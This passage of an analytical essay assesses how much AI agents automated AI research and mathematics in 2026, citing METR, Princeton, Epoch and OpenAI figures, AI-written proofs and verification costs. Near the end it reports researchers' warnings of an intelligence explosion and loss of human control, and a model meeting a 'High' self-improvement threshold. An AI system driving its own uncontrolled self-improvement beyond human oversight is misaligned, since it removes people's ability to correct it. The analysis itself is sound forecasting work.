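Agents have done less well where people have already found most of the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used this contest to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of people's working time, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5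 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The best agent was better value than a person only for budgets up to about $3,300. The contest's organiser thought 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, though many weren't very original.

A group led from Princeton tested agents on research with no score to aim for. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the agents were given the main question from one of two unpublished papers and had six days to write their own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

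The agents had no trouble reading the literature, setting up computers and running hundreds of experiments. They proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and made no major changes to their approach afterwards. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

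The main agent in these trials was Claude Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal. A model can therefore come close to the best expert at choosing experiments for a fixed problem and still fail badly at running a whole project. Two papers are very little evidence, though, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. Opus 5.5 is also nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal.

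Newer models still have some of the same faults. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault may be the most serious for automated research, because millions of copies of a system will not learn much if they can't tell which of two results is better.

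### AI agents at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in real research inside the lab, its agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's report and a Russian summary of it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show that the rates differ greatly between kinds of work.

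| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the change since March is hard to interpret. They may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have started giving them harder work, which would hide some of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that researchers can now test some experimental tools in a day instead of several, but that apparently finished work often contains mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

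OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people, or 30% of its compute in a separate question. A team willing to lose 40% of its people apparently thinks six people with agents can do the work of ten without them. If people and compute matter as much as the 2022 AI Impacts survey implied, either trade implies agents speed up research by about a quarter. This is far below the doubling METR estimated for Anthropic. OpenAI's staff may underestimate how much they now rely on agents, or Anthropic's rapid progress may have had other causes too.

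The best evidence on who makes breakthroughs is where OpenAI's recent ideas came from. The company asked researchers about the main ideas behind two models, GPT-6 Astra from September and GPT-6.2 Astra from November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for initial training credited people with every main idea in the first model. For the second, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights, and another said an idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas in both models.

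People may overstate their own contribution when they work with an AI. Even allowing for that, AI seems to have had almost no part in the main ideas behind a leading model in September and a small part by November. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

AI is already a good substitute for some of the staff labs used to hire. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. So the number of engineers a lab can recruit probably matters less than it did two years ago, but the people who supply its main ideas are still hard to replace.

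### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems have gone much further in mathematics than in AI research. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, they have solved problems in fields including geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. AI systems have also produced a few such results in physics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them largely on its own.

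The AI systems did more than search huge numbers of cases for exceptions to conjectures. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. When an AI system proves something that generations of mathematicians could not, its proof probably contains at least one new idea. The claim some researchers made in interviews a year earlier, that language models will only ever produce typical ideas, is therefore hard to defend.

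One result is evidence about how replaceable discoverers are. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but in the determinant half of the products have a minus sign. This allows a short cut, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The permanent has no minus signs, and the proofs show that it has no comparable short cut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote at the time that both proofs came with versions that a program can check.

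Mathematicians had worked on this problem for nearly fifty years, so two solutions on the same day are unlikely to be a coincidence. The models at both labs had probably become good enough within the same few months. Ogburn and Thomas explained multiple discovery in a similar way in 1922, though here what had been missing was a capable enough AI system. Without Anthropic, the world would probably have had the proof within hours. The exact date is weaker evidence, because a lab that already has a proof will naturally publish it as soon as a competitor does.

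However, people have not become equally replaceable. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, also released an AI-assisted proof with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. He contributed to two of the year's biggest results, much as Sutskever contributed to several breakthroughs in AI. Like Sutskever at OpenAI, Alpöge had early access to some of the best AI systems, but so did many of his colleagues.

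### Why a proof is easier to check than an AI experiment

In October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of new results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. A 91% failure rate does little harm if bad proofs are easy to reject. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language, regardless of who had the idea or how many earlier attempts failed. Without such a check, mistakes can go unnoticed, and OpenAI withdrew three of its papers the day after publication because of a sign error.

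AI researchers have to pay for an experiment to find out whether an idea works. If each test cost $100,000, trying 4,000 ideas would cost $400 million. The results are also noisy. Suppose that 1% of a lab's ideas are real improvements, and that 80% of those pass an affordable experiment, but so do 5% of the rest. Then only 14% of the ideas that pass are real improvements. If a researcher with better taste proposes ideas of which 10% are real improvements, that share rises to 64%. If experiments were perfectly accurate, every idea that passed would be a real improvement in both cases, and better taste would only save time.

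Small experiments can also give the wrong answer, as they would have about the transformer. A lab can test only a few ideas at large scale, however many its AI systems propose. A conjecture comes with an exact definition of success, but AI researchers often have to decide for themselves what to measure. The agents in the Princeton trials were particularly bad at judging whether they had achieved anything.

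Much of AI research is easy to measure, though, including choosing training data, speeding up code and tuning training methods. This work has produced many of the routine improvements of recent years. AI systems will therefore probably take over the routine improvements first and the rare large ideas last. That would speed up progress well before AI could replace the people who come up with new paradigms.

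AI systems might also get better at predicting the results of experiments, which would let labs run fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments and asked them to predict the score of the next one. A crude method is to assume the next score will match the last. The best models have closed about half the gap between that method's errors and the smallest errors that random variation allows. On the current trend, future models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. If verification is the main obstacle, this trend suggests a somewhat later date for full automation than the trend in choosing experiments does.

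### Targets and warnings

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

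If the odds of success in OpenAI's own figures keep rising as fast as they did between March and October 2026, agents will complete about 92% of both the two-to-four-hour and the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help by March 2028. That would make them excellent assistants. But a research project that lasts months contains hundreds of such tasks, and the hardest part is often deciding which are worth doing. The target looks achievable for research where results have a clear score, but doubtful for other research.

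OpenAI's classification of its own models also suggests that automation is getting closer. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

In late September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months or less. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, writing in a personal capacity. They cite Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only light supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Some of their tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research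 projects by mid-2028. A single company might then run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

Mid-2028 is close to OpenAI's target, but the two dates are not independent, since Pachocki is responsible for the target and helped to write the mid-2028 estimate. People at the labs have a financial interest in being believed, but the warning is not very promotional, since it lists loss of human control among the risks and calls for governments to prepare. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki had called earlier that month for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

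A general slowdown could delay superhuman AI more than losing any group of researchers would, but limits on a single model might have very little effect. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers moved chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

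### Who would make the breakthroughs

If OpenAI meets its target, someone who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish more than three years too late to take part. The number of talented students entering the field would therefore no longer affect when superhuman AI arrived. Today's researchers would do nearly all the remaining human work, and the most important thing they built would be the system that took over their work. They would decide which research skills to train first and how to check the results, and later systems would build on those decisions.

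Discoveries would then mostly come from wherever the chips were. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to Live Science. One person would need about 440 years to work that many hours. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic paid for its nine alignment agents, the work would cost about $19 million, which few university departments could pay for one attempt at a problem. A lab could carry on after losing its best people if it kept its chips and AI systems, but a brilliant group without chips would struggle to compete.

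If AI systems instead kept improving at tasks with a clear score but remained poor at choosing problems and recognising important results, each person with excellent taste could direct a great deal of AI labour. Losing a hundred leading researchers in 2028 might then cause a longer delay than losing them today. Researchers at OpenAI already differ widely in how much AI labour they use. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents' work a day, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Heavy users don't necessarily have better ideas, but when they do, agents widen their lead over other researchers.

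AI systems have only just matched good experts at choosing experiments for a fixed problem. They will probably take another one to three years to become as good at choosing the problems, so exceptional people are likely to remain important until between late 2027 and late 2029. Those people could matter for longer if progress depends on an idea whose value appears only at very large scale, because a lab could test only a few such ideas and would have to trust somebody's judgement about which ones to try.
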